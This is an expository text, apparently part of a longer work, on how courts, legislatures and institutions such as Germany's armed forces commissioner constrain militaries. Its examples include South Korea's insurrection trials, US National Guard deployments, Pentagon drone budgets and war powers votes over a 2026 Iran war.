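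A month later, in January 2025, Yoon had more success with another armed force, his presidential security service, which used barbed wire and lines of guards to block investigators who had a warrant for his arrest. Investigators arrested him on a second attempt, when many guards stood aside. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year prison sentence for the obstruction and related offences, the first final conviction in his criminal cases (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

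In the main case, a Seoul court gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. It ruled that using troops to paralyse the Assembly was an attempt to subvert the constitution. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was sentenced to 30 years in prison, and the national police chief to 12. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports that the appeal court is expected to rule on the life sentence in January 2027.

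Courts have also tried people who passed on Yoon's orders. In October 2026 an appeal court cut the sentence of the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, from 25 years to nine but upheld his conviction for playing a key role in the insurrection. He had told officials to prepare for travel bans and to check prison capacity. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) quotes the court as saying that, given his career, he must have known the decree was unconstitutional. This resembles the test of manifest illegality, except that the court judged Park by what an experienced lawyer would know.

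Another case shows how hard it can be to recognise an unlawful order. In October 2024 South Korea's military flew drones over Pyongyang, the North's capital. Courts found that Yoon had wanted to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, though he says he was responding to the rubbish-carrying balloons it had sent south. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23. *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, by Shin and Lee, reports that the court also gave the head of the drone command a suspended sentence of two and a half years on charges that included concealing the operation. A drone operator who knew only the route could not have known whether the flight was a provocation or an ordinary military response.

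### Soldiers on American streets

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act covers the National Guard, the part-time forces that governors normally command, only while the Guard is under federal command.

The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also send them without the state's consent, for example when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. George H. W. Bush last invoked the act in 1992, during riots in Los Angeles, after California's governor asked for help.

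In June 2025 Donald Trump relied on a different law when he took command of 4,000 members of the California National Guard during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. That law applies only if there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion, or the danger of either, or if the president "is unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

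A federal judge, Charles Breyer, quickly ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order and said that judges owed the president great deference. In September 2025 Breyer ruled that troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up traffic blockades and controlling crowds. The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold too.

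Trump also tried to send Guard troops to Portland and Chicago. The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court, which refused on 23 December 2025 to let the deployment go ahead. It held that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military, not civilian agents such as immigration officers. A president can therefore use this provision only if the military has separate legal authority to enforce the law and cannot do the job alone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use the regular military more often, instead of the Guard.

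The Ninth Circuit reversed its position on 23 October 2026, after federal command of the Guard in Los Angeles had ended. It held by two to one that the protests were not a rebellion, although some had been violent. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that the court considers a rebellion to be violent, armed, organised and directed against the government as a whole. The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling, but RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the majority did not want it to avoid a binding precedent by withdrawing. The dissenting judge would have allowed the withdrawal. UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful* notes that a deployment in Washington, D.C., was continuing on a different legal basis.

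The ruling binds later panels of the Ninth Circuit, but it came sixteen months after the troops arrived. A Guard member ordered in June 2025 to stand outside a federal building could not have known how judges would read the statute, and guarding a door is not obviously a crime. Refusing would have risked a conviction. The same soldier would clearly have had a duty to refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, whether or not the deployment was lawful. Courts, though slow in this case, are therefore better placed than individual soldiers to stop an unlawful deployment.

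### The argument over reminding soldiers

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence experience, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not name a specific order. At the time, the Guard deployments were in court, and officials in the United States and Britain were questioning the legality of military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

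Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH!" In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain and one of the six lawmakers in the video, and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury refused to indict the lawmakers, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment as retaliation for protected speech.

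Hegseth accepts that soldiers have a duty to refuse patently illegal orders. Cole's *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026) quotes him as arguing that Kelly's statements, taken together, showed an intent to make troops refuse lawful ones. The government compares Kelly to Levy, the army doctor, but Levy was on active duty and urged soldiers to disobey particular orders, while Kelly is a retired officer and a senator who helps oversee the military. At a hearing in May 2026 the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never said "disobey lawful orders", according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Two of the three appeal judges seemed to favour Kelly, and one of them observed that the Naval Academy teaches every cadet the duty to refuse illegal orders.

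The government has a better argument about how soldiers might understand the video. Because the lawmakers criticised the administration without naming an illegal order, a young soldier could have concluded that they meant the Guard deployments or the boat strikes, and refused to take part. The soldier, not the senator, would then have faced a court-martial. This is a reason for lawmakers to explain the difference between a doubtful order and an obviously criminal one, but a weak reason to punish an accurate statement of the law. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reported that the government's appeal was still pending in mid-September 2026 and that Leon's order remained in force.

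## How legislatures control money, organisation and inspection

A legislature controls the army's money, its disciplinary law and much of its organisation. It can therefore act earlier than courts, which rule on orders already given, sometimes too late to affect the outcome.

### Consent that expires

James II of England kept a large army in peacetime, camped part of it outside London and gave commissions to Catholics whom the law barred from holding them. After he fled, Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights of 1689 that keeping a standing army in peacetime without its consent was illegal.

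In the same year, soldiers at Ipswich mutinied in support of James. English law gave courts-martial no power to punish mutiny or desertion at home in peacetime. Parliament granted that power for about seven months in a Mutiny Act, then renewed the act a year at a time for most of the next two centuries. If Parliament had refused, the army would still have existed, but its officers could not have used lawful punishment to keep discipline.

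Britain still does this on a longer cycle. The Armed Forces Act 2006 contains the disciplinary law for all three services, and it lapses unless Parliament passes a new act every five years and approves an extension in each year between. The 2021 act allows extensions only to the end of 2026, so Parliament must pass another act to keep discipline enforceable in 2027. Members of Parliament are very unlikely to refuse, since that would wreck the army they rely on. In practice, the renewal guarantees them a chance to change the law. In 2011, for example, they used the five-yearly bill to make ministers report every year on the treatment of soldiers and veterans.

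The United States Constitution bars Congress from appropriating money to "raise and support armies" for longer than two years, which is also the length of a term in the House of Representatives. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 that this limit would force Congress to debate the army regularly and vote on it in front of the electorate. The Constitution sets no such limit on appropriations for the navy.

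Government lawyers later narrowed the rule, holding in opinions of 1904 and 1948 that it covers the upkeep of soldiers but not the weapons an army uses. Congress now usually gives the Pentagon three years to commit money for weapons and five for ships. The oldest legislative controls in both countries therefore apply to soldiers, who need pay and discipline. An army that replaced many of its soldiers with machines would depend less on those renewals.

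Even control over soldiers' pay has gaps. When Congress let funding lapse in October 2025, the Trump administration paid the troops with about $8 billion of research money left over from earlier appropriations. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, but few politicians wanted to be seen stopping soldiers' pay. A president with large unspent balances can therefore keep paying troops for some time without a new vote in Congress.

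### The autonomous weapons budget for 2027

The Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to speed up the development and purchase of drones and other unmanned systems. The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden administration programme to field thousands of cheap drones.

A US defence programme normally needs two laws each year, an authorization that permits and regulates it and an appropriation that pays for it. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget and that the Pentagon wanted the other $53.6 billion through budget reconciliation.

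The reconciliation procedure lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The armed services committees draft the defence part of a reconciliation bill, rather than the appropriations committees that normally decide how much each programme gets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Congress first used reconciliation for defence appropriations in 2025, Defense One (2026) reports. That year's law provided about $152 billion for national defence, some of it for broad purposes, and Congress did not attach the usual report linking each provision to a budget line.

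Published figures for the group's budget differ mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $225.9 million | Money the group received for 2026 |
| $1 billion | Regular request for 2027 |
| $53.6 billion | Reconciliation request for 2027 |
| $54.6 billion | The two 2027 requests together |
| $50 billion | Hegseth's figure in October 2026, apparently the reconciliation request in round numbers |
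| $3 billion | Senate appropriators' proposal in November 2026, possibly on top of the $1 billion |

The $50 billion comes from Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

The full request was about 240 times what the group received for 2026, but this probably exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and brought their oversight together for the first time (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). Earlier budgets presumably funded some of that work elsewhere. The regular request alone was a little over four times the 2026 amount.

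The request is also not a budget for autonomous weapons in the strict sense. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department, calls the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea
- $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones
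- $13.5 billion for a logistics network
- $4.5 billion for software and controls that let unmanned systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and support

Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems, and many of those may be remotely piloted or unarmed. None of these figures shows how much the Pentagon plans to spend on weapons that choose their own targets.

### From request to audit

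The five parts are so large that outsiders can tell little from them. The Department of War's public document describes each in a few sentences and offers more information only at a higher level of classification. The same document lists 53 F-35 fighters by model and price, so the Pentagon can itemise a reconciliation request when it chooses to. Drones change faster than fighters, which is a fair reason not to fix every model a year ahead, but that does not explain why the document gives no rough quantities. Legislators with access to the secret version can learn more, but they cannot share it with voters or with an engineer outside government who might find a mistake.

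The Pentagon also requested the money as research and development funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force planning for the Joint Staff, told reporters that the money would mostly pay for rapid innovation, and that research funds can buy equipment but usually not in large quantities. Yet the budget overview describes "mass procurement" of small drones. Congress separates research from purchasing so that it can ask whether a weapon works before paying for thousands, and asking this is harder when one research account covers both.

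Hearings let legislators question officials directly, but the answers can be vague. In March 2026 a witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the group's mission was to match what forces need with new technology and industrial capacity, which could describe almost any purchasing office. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the next month that officials had been "tight-lipped" about the group's work and progress. To get past such answers, a senator needs to know which test results to ask for. The Office of Technology Assessment used to give Congress that kind of advice, but Congress closed it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken on some of this work, but members still have far fewer engineers than the Pentagon and its contractors.

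The two chambers began with authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its bill in June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. Both bills would authorise the $1 billion regular request in full, but the Senate committee's would withhold some of the group's money, and some of the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier defence laws had required. The Pentagon had ignored those requirements, which carried no penalty. By withholding money, a legislature can penalise a failure to report.

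The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27. It gave the group the same $1 billion and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee that objected has a Republican majority, but the plan would reduce its power.

Committees can also seek information from the companies that build the systems. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November 2026 Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and work with it on them. This gives companies that depend on Pentagon contracts another reason to be careful about what they tell a critical committee.

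Audit is the last of these controls. The Pentagon failed all eight of its full financial audits from 2018 to 2025, and Congress has ordered it to pass one by the end of 2028. A clean audit would show that the accounts are accurate, for example that the drones on the books exist and that the Pentagon paid the recorded price for them, but not that the drones work or that anyone needed them. The Government Accountability Office can investigate those questions, but it may report after officials have signed the contracts. Under the reconciliation plan, the group would have up to five years to spend its money but could choose to spend it in two.

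### The Senate appropriators' response

On 16 November 2026 the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill. It moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had sought through reconciliation into regular appropriations, according to MeriTalk. The bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, with "an additional $3 billion" for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which summarises a Breaking Defense report, omits the word "additional". The group would get either $3 billion or $4 billion, depending on whether the $3 billion is additional. Either amount is at least 13 times its 2026 budget, but no more than about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for. Since the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request also covers defence against drones, the $6.2 billion may be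 the fairer comparison.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the administration chose reconciliation because it suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology, and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. An office that must spend its money quickly may buy whatever is available, even if a better drone is a year away.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* answers that steady annual funding gives companies a better reason to build factories than a single large sum. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The administration had presented that money as urgent. Even if slow spending was part of the plan, as Hurst could reply, it is hard to defend a fast procedure with little scrutiny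 as urgent when half the money was still uncommitted almost a year later.

The committee's stronger argument, though it does not put it this way, is that regular appropriations made senators weigh drones against pay and other weapons, whereas reconciliation would have put the drone money on top of everything else. Its bill totals $1.073 trillion, almost exactly what the administration requested for the same accounts, but adds nearly $92 billion for the committee's priorities. The committee must therefore have taken a similar amount from other parts of the request. One apparent saving is military pay, which would rise by 3.6 per cent instead of the 5 to 7 per cent the administration wanted.

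The Pentagon seems willing to make similar trade-offs itself. It would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if reconciliation failed, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). Congress would have to agree to any such large cut.

The Senate bill is still a committee proposal. When The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) described it in mid-November, the committee had set no date to debate it, no reconciliation package had advanced, and the government was running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, so Republicans have only until early January to pass a reconciliation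 package on their own votes. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, says Congress is already "out of time".

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress's constitutional power to raise and regulate the armed forces also lets it decide how to organise them. In 1986, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress passed a law creating Special Operations Command and giving it its own budget. Members thought the army, navy and air force had neglected their commandos, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 had strengthened that view.

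Drones have prompted a similar proposal. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robotic warfare command, led by a four-star officer, in its authorization bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". These would let the command control people, money and purchasing as well as direct forces in operations (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*). The target date is 1 October 2027.

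Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that the command requires statutory authorisation. The need is clearest for powers like those of a military service. The U.S. Code already allows the president to establish combatant commands and notify Congress afterwards, and George W. Bush set up Africa Command in 2007 without a special law. But he could not have given it the separate budget and purchasing powers that Congress gave Special Operations Command.

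Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the planning, called Project Agincourt, circulated a one-page memo on 30 November 2026. In it, they told officials to discuss the new powers with Congress by 31 December and to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Hegseth can move existing drone offices under one chief, delegate his own contracting powers to that chief and order the services to create careers in robotics, a step the memo scheduled for 4 December. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, has already announced an autonomous warfare command for its own region. But a secretary can delegate only powers he already has, so Hegseth cannot use the memo to give his new command money that Congress has not appropriated, or a permanent four-star commander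 without a Senate vote. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

Senators proposed such a command before Hegseth did, so the disagreement is likely to be about terms, such as who approves its purchases and what it must report. Delegation would weaken Congress's position on those terms. By the time members vote on whether to recognise the command, it might already have staff, contracts and forces that depend on it, which would make it much harder to reject than a command that did not yet exist.

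### Germany's parliamentary commissioner

Budget committees learn about a military mainly from documents that its own ministry has prepared. Since 1956 Germany's constitution has provided for a second source, a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. The commissioner, an idea West Germany took from Sweden, protects soldiers' basic rights and helps the Bundestag, the lower house, supervise the military.

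The Bundestag elects the commissioner for five years by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a majority of all its members to win. The commissioner may not hold a seat in the Bundestag while in office. Henning Otte, a Christian Democrat who had specialised in defence as a member of parliament, became commissioner in 2025.

German law lets the commissioner visit any unit without notice and demand files from the defence ministry and everyone under it. Only the minister or the minister's permanent deputy can refuse. They need compelling reasons of secrecy and must justify the refusal to the Bundestag's defence committee. By contrast, an American committee chairman usually has to negotiate with the Pentagon to visit a base or see a file.

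Any soldier can write to the commissioner without telling a superior, and superiors may not punish a soldier for doing so. The office does not act on anonymous letters, though it can keep a name confidential. In recent years it has opened roughly 4,000 cases a year, of which 2,000 to 3,000 began with a personal complaint, from a force of about 180,000. Many complaints concern pay, promotion or living quarters, and others involve bullying, sexual harassment or extremism. A rise in complaints may mean only that more soldiers trust the office, so the number does not measure how badly the army treats them.

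Individual complaints can reveal a failure of policy. In 2022 Germany set up a special fund of 100 billion euros, outside the ordinary budget, to re-equip its forces. The following March Eva Högl, then the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, reported that none of the money had reached soldiers in 2022 and that the forces had too little of everything. She knew this partly because soldiers had told her what they lacked.

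The commissioner cannot give orders, overturn a promotion or dismiss an officer. He can recommend changes, pass cases to prosecutors and embarrass the minister in a yearly report to the Bundestag, but Högl and her predecessors complained about dilapidated barracks for years without getting them repaired. The parties also choose the commissioner, sometimes as part of a coalition bargain. Because much of the office's information comes from soldiers, the office is better suited to finding bullying in a barracks than flaws in targeting software, and it would receive less information from a unit with few people.

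For decades, Germany's defence ministry has had to bring each contract worth more than 25 million euros to the Bundestag's budget committee. This has slowed procurement and sometimes let members favour factories in their own districts. By contrast, the Pentagon's public budget request listed $16.9 billion for unmanned systems as a single entry.

### Two civilian masters

Officers who answer to both a president and a legislature can play one off against the other, and Huntington argued in 1957 that this keeps drawing American officers into politics. In *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), Deborah Avant blamed divided civilian control for the US Army's reluctance to adapt to guerrilla warfare in Vietnam. The British army, which answered to one cabinet, had adapted faster in Malaya. Her account of the army's incentives is persuasive, but the wars differed in many other ways,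 including the outside help the guerrillas received.

Senior American naval officers openly took their case to Congress in 1949, after Defence Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled a large aircraft carrier. They told the House Armed Services Committee that the air force's new B-36 bomber was a poor substitute. The head of the navy, Admiral Louis Denfeld, supported them and lost his post within weeks. The navy got its large carriers anyway, after war broke out in Korea. Congress has sometimes invited such appeals. A 2016 law required the heads of the services to send it lists of items left out of the president's budget.

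Feaver's model helps to show when a second master strengthens control. In the earlier illustration, officers gain 3 from shirking and lose 10 if punished. Suppose a president acting alone would detect 40 per cent of shirking and punish every case detected. The expected loss is 4, so officers comply. Congressional inquiries raise detection to 70 per cent, but allies in Congress now shield some of the officers caught. If they shield half, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, and officers still comply. If they shield two-thirds, it falls to about 2.3, less than the gain of 3, and officers shirk.

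Congress strengthens civilian control when it exposes what officers are doing, but weakens it by protecting them from the consequences. Powell's case in 1993 came close to such protection, because powerful members took his side. Congress has its own right to know, so an officer who gives a committee an honest answer that the defence secretary dislikes is not playing Congress off against the executive.

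The Autonomous Warfare Command could create new opportunities for such games. The services already run their own drone programmes, and nobody has settled how the command will work with them. If the air force or navy expects to lose money to the command, it could easily complain to the armed services committees. Some complaints would be self-interested, but others might be Congress's only warning that the command is buying drones that do not work.

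A parliamentary system largely avoids this problem, because the ministers who run the army usually lead the majority that approves its budget. But that majority has less reason to press its own ministers for answers. In Washington, appropriators in the president's own party resisted the reconciliation request, partly to defend their committee powers.

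## Who may order the use of force, from parliamentary votes to nuclear launch

Democracies differ in who may send the armed forces to fight. Germany gives its parliament a veto, Britain leaves the decision to the prime minister under a disputed custom, and the United States divides it between Congress and the president, who can usually act first. The American president can also order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement.

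### Germany: parliament votes first

In July 1994, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, before it sends soldiers into armed operations abroad. A simple majority is enough. The constitution does not explicitly state this requirement, but the court held that it follows from the constitution having created a "parliamentary army". The case concerned German forces in the Adriatic, over Bosnia and in Somalia.

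The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, its area, legal basis, duration and cost, the maximum number of soldiers, and what they will be equipped to do. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so any bargaining happens before the vote. Mandates usually last a year or less, after which ministers have to defend the mission again. The Bundestag can withdraw its consent at any time.

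Under the act, the government can deploy soldiers before parliament votes if danger is imminent, but it must ask the Bundestag for approval immediately and bring them home if the Bundestag refuses. A small, low-risk mission goes ahead without a debate unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members ask for one within seven days.

A government can try to avoid a required parliamentary vote by denying that a mission is an armed operation. In early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, German crews flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey, and the German government called the flights routine. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag should have voted, because there were concrete grounds to expect that the crews would take part in fighting. The Bundestag's veto is strong partly because a court will decide which missions it covers.

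The Bundestag has never refused a government's request to deploy troops. Members may be too compliant, or ministers may ask only when they know they will win. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was not sure his coalition would support joining the American campaign after the 11 September attacks, so he combined the vote with a vote of confidence in his government. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. Some members who opposed the deployment voted for it to keep the government in office, so the result is a poor measure of how many supported going to war.

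### Britain: a custom that ministers interpret

The royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers inherited from the Crown, legally allows a British prime minister to send the armed forces to war without asking Parliament. Tony Blair nevertheless gave the House of Commons a vote before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. By 2011 the *Cabinet Manual*, the government's guide to its own procedures, acknowledged a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate before the government commits troops, except in an emergency.

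In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support military action in principle against Syria's government, which had killed civilians with chemical weapons. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and dropped the plan, although the law did not require him to. Two days later Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve American strikes, which also never took place.

The Commons later approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and then in Syria. But in April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites while Parliament was in recess, citing the need for speed and secrecy. Rishi Sunak ordered strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen in January 2024 without a vote. Keir Starmer had promised in 2020 to make the Commons' consent a legal requirement, but as prime minister he joined American strikes on the Houthis in April 2025 without a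 vote. By then he had said that the promise covered sustained campaigns, not limited strikes.

The convention still seems to apply to large deployments that leave time for a debate. But ministers decide which operations count as limited, and courts do not enforce conventions. Since 2013, any prime minister who expects to lose a vote has had a reason to call the operation limited.

### What the War Powers Resolution requires

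Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars it had not approved. It sets four main requirements:

- The president must consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities "in every possible instance".
- Within 48 hours of sending them into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, he must report to Congress.
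- He must withdraw them within 60 days of the date when he submitted that report or should have done so, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war or otherwise authorised the operation.
- He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it while he brings them home.

The 60 days do not give a president authority to fight (ABC News, 2026), though people often describe them as a free period for doing so. At a Brookings discussion, the lawyer Tess Bridgeman called the 60-day clock a backstop for the president's duty to ask Congress before starting a war.

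Presidents of both parties have avoided the deadline by interpreting the law narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya was too limited to count as "hostilities". Other administrations have treated a long series of strikes as separate episodes, each with its own 60 days. Anderson (2026) notes in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that Joe Biden justified several rounds of strikes on Iranian-backed militias this way, a practice one critic calls "salami slicing".

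Congress designed the War Powers Resolution so that simple majorities in both chambers could end a war through a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can impose new legal duties only through a measure that goes to the president for signature. According to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026), most lawyers therefore conclude that a concurrent resolution cannot force a withdrawal. A joint resolution can, but the president may veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain the veto and allow the president to continue a war that majorities in both chambers oppose.

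Courts have rarely helped enforce the 60-day limit. Judges have dismissed lawsuits over it because they saw a political question for the elected branches to settle, or because the people suing lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing. Anderson thinks soldiers whom the president sends into the fighting would have a better claim to it. During the Vietnam War, courts consistently let soldiers facing deployment bring such cases.

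### Iran in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran tested nearly every part of this law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | American and Israeli strikes begin |
| 2 March | Trump reports to Congress, which starts the 60-day clock |
| 7 April | Ceasefire |
| 13 April | American blockade of Iranian ports begins |
| 1 May | The 60 days end, and Trump writes that hostilities "have terminated" |
| 3 June | The House passes a concurrent resolution to end the war, 215–208 |
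| 23 June | The Senate passes it too, 50–48 |
| 24 June | The White House asks for $87.6 billion, mostly for the war |
| 7 July | American military action resumes |
| 23 July | The House passes another resolution, 214–208, and the Senate rejects a separate one, 47–49 |
| 24 September | The Senate rejects a House-passed resolution, 49–50 |
| 19 November | The Senate rejects another, 48–51 |

Trump based the argument in his letter of 1 May on the lack of any exchange of fire since the ceasefire. Anderson finds two main weaknesses in this argument. First, the law also covers situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume the attacks. Second, a blockade is a traditional act of war that works only if ships believe the navy will use force. On 19 April American forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Just Security also argues that operations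 continuing after the ceasefire were hostilities even under the administration's own definition.

The administration was inconsistent about how a ceasefire affects the clock. Hegseth suggested to senators that it could "pause or stop" the clock, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). If the clock had paused on 7 April and restarted when fighting resumed on 7 July, the remaining 24 days would have run out on 31 July. If the July fighting had counted as a new war, the deadline would have been about 7 September. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) warns that under the second theory a president could alternate short bursts of force with ceasefires and never need approval.

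Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that Trump told Congress about the renewed fighting. By 22 July, American forces had bombed Iran for 12 nights in a row, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. After a second ceasefire, officials went back to avoiding the word "war". Vice President JD Vance said in September that he "wouldn't call it a war right now", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026).

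In June, for the first time, both chambers passed a concurrent resolution under the War Powers Resolution to end a conflict, but Trump ignored it. The measure's lack of legal force affected how senators voted on it. A day after the Senate passed it, and after an angry lunch with Trump, some Republicans switched sides and blocked a joint resolution that would have had legal force. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes Thom Tillis, a Republican who supported the House's resolution in September but opposed the next one in November. He said that because the resolution would not go to the president, it was "just a statement from Congress", and he had already made that statement. Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*, reports that Bill Cassidy, who had helped pass the June resolution, opposed both later ones.

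Anderson argues that even a symbolic vote has some legal effect. Government lawyers say the president may use force without Congress's approval if the operation serves important national interests and is too limited in nature, scope and duration to amount to a war. They base much of this claim on two centuries in which Congress let presidents do so. A vote by both chambers against a war is evidence that Congress does not accept it. Such a vote may also make judges more willing to hear a case, since several courts have said they might step in if Congress and the president reached an open deadlock.

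Nobody has yet won such a case over Iran. Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue* reports that in July the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks filed a resolution to make the House sue. On 24 September an Iranian-American advocacy group asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. To show standing, it cited the deaths, injuries and losses of its members' relatives in Iran, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. A lawsuit by the House would probably have a better chance, and the Democrats who take control in January could authorise one.

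### Paying for the war

A president can veto a resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of its votes to override him. To get money, he needs Congress to act, and the Senate usually requires 60 votes. The Korea Times' *Trump asks Congress for more funds to fight Iran* (2026) reports that $67.15 billion of the $87.6 billion Trump requested on 24 June was for the military. TAG24's *Trump seeks $88 billion in extra funding, mostly for Iran war* lists $21 billion for munitions and other capabilities, $17.3 billion for operations and $12.1 billion for classified programmes. The rest of the package included help for farmers and the renovation of a New York railway station.

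The Congressional Budget Office put the direct cost of the Iran war at about $38 billion up to 1 August, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul*. The White House's $87 billion request may count replacement weapons differently, but the gap gives some support to Senator Patty Murray's complaint, reported in KATC's *White House requests $87 billion from Congress for Iran war*, that the request was also an attempt to fund unrelated Pentagon priorities.

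Congress had not approved the request by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the House adopted a budget plan in July allowing $60 billion for the war, but that the Senate had not acted. The war had continued anyway because the Pentagon could draw on roughly $1 trillion that Congress had already provided.

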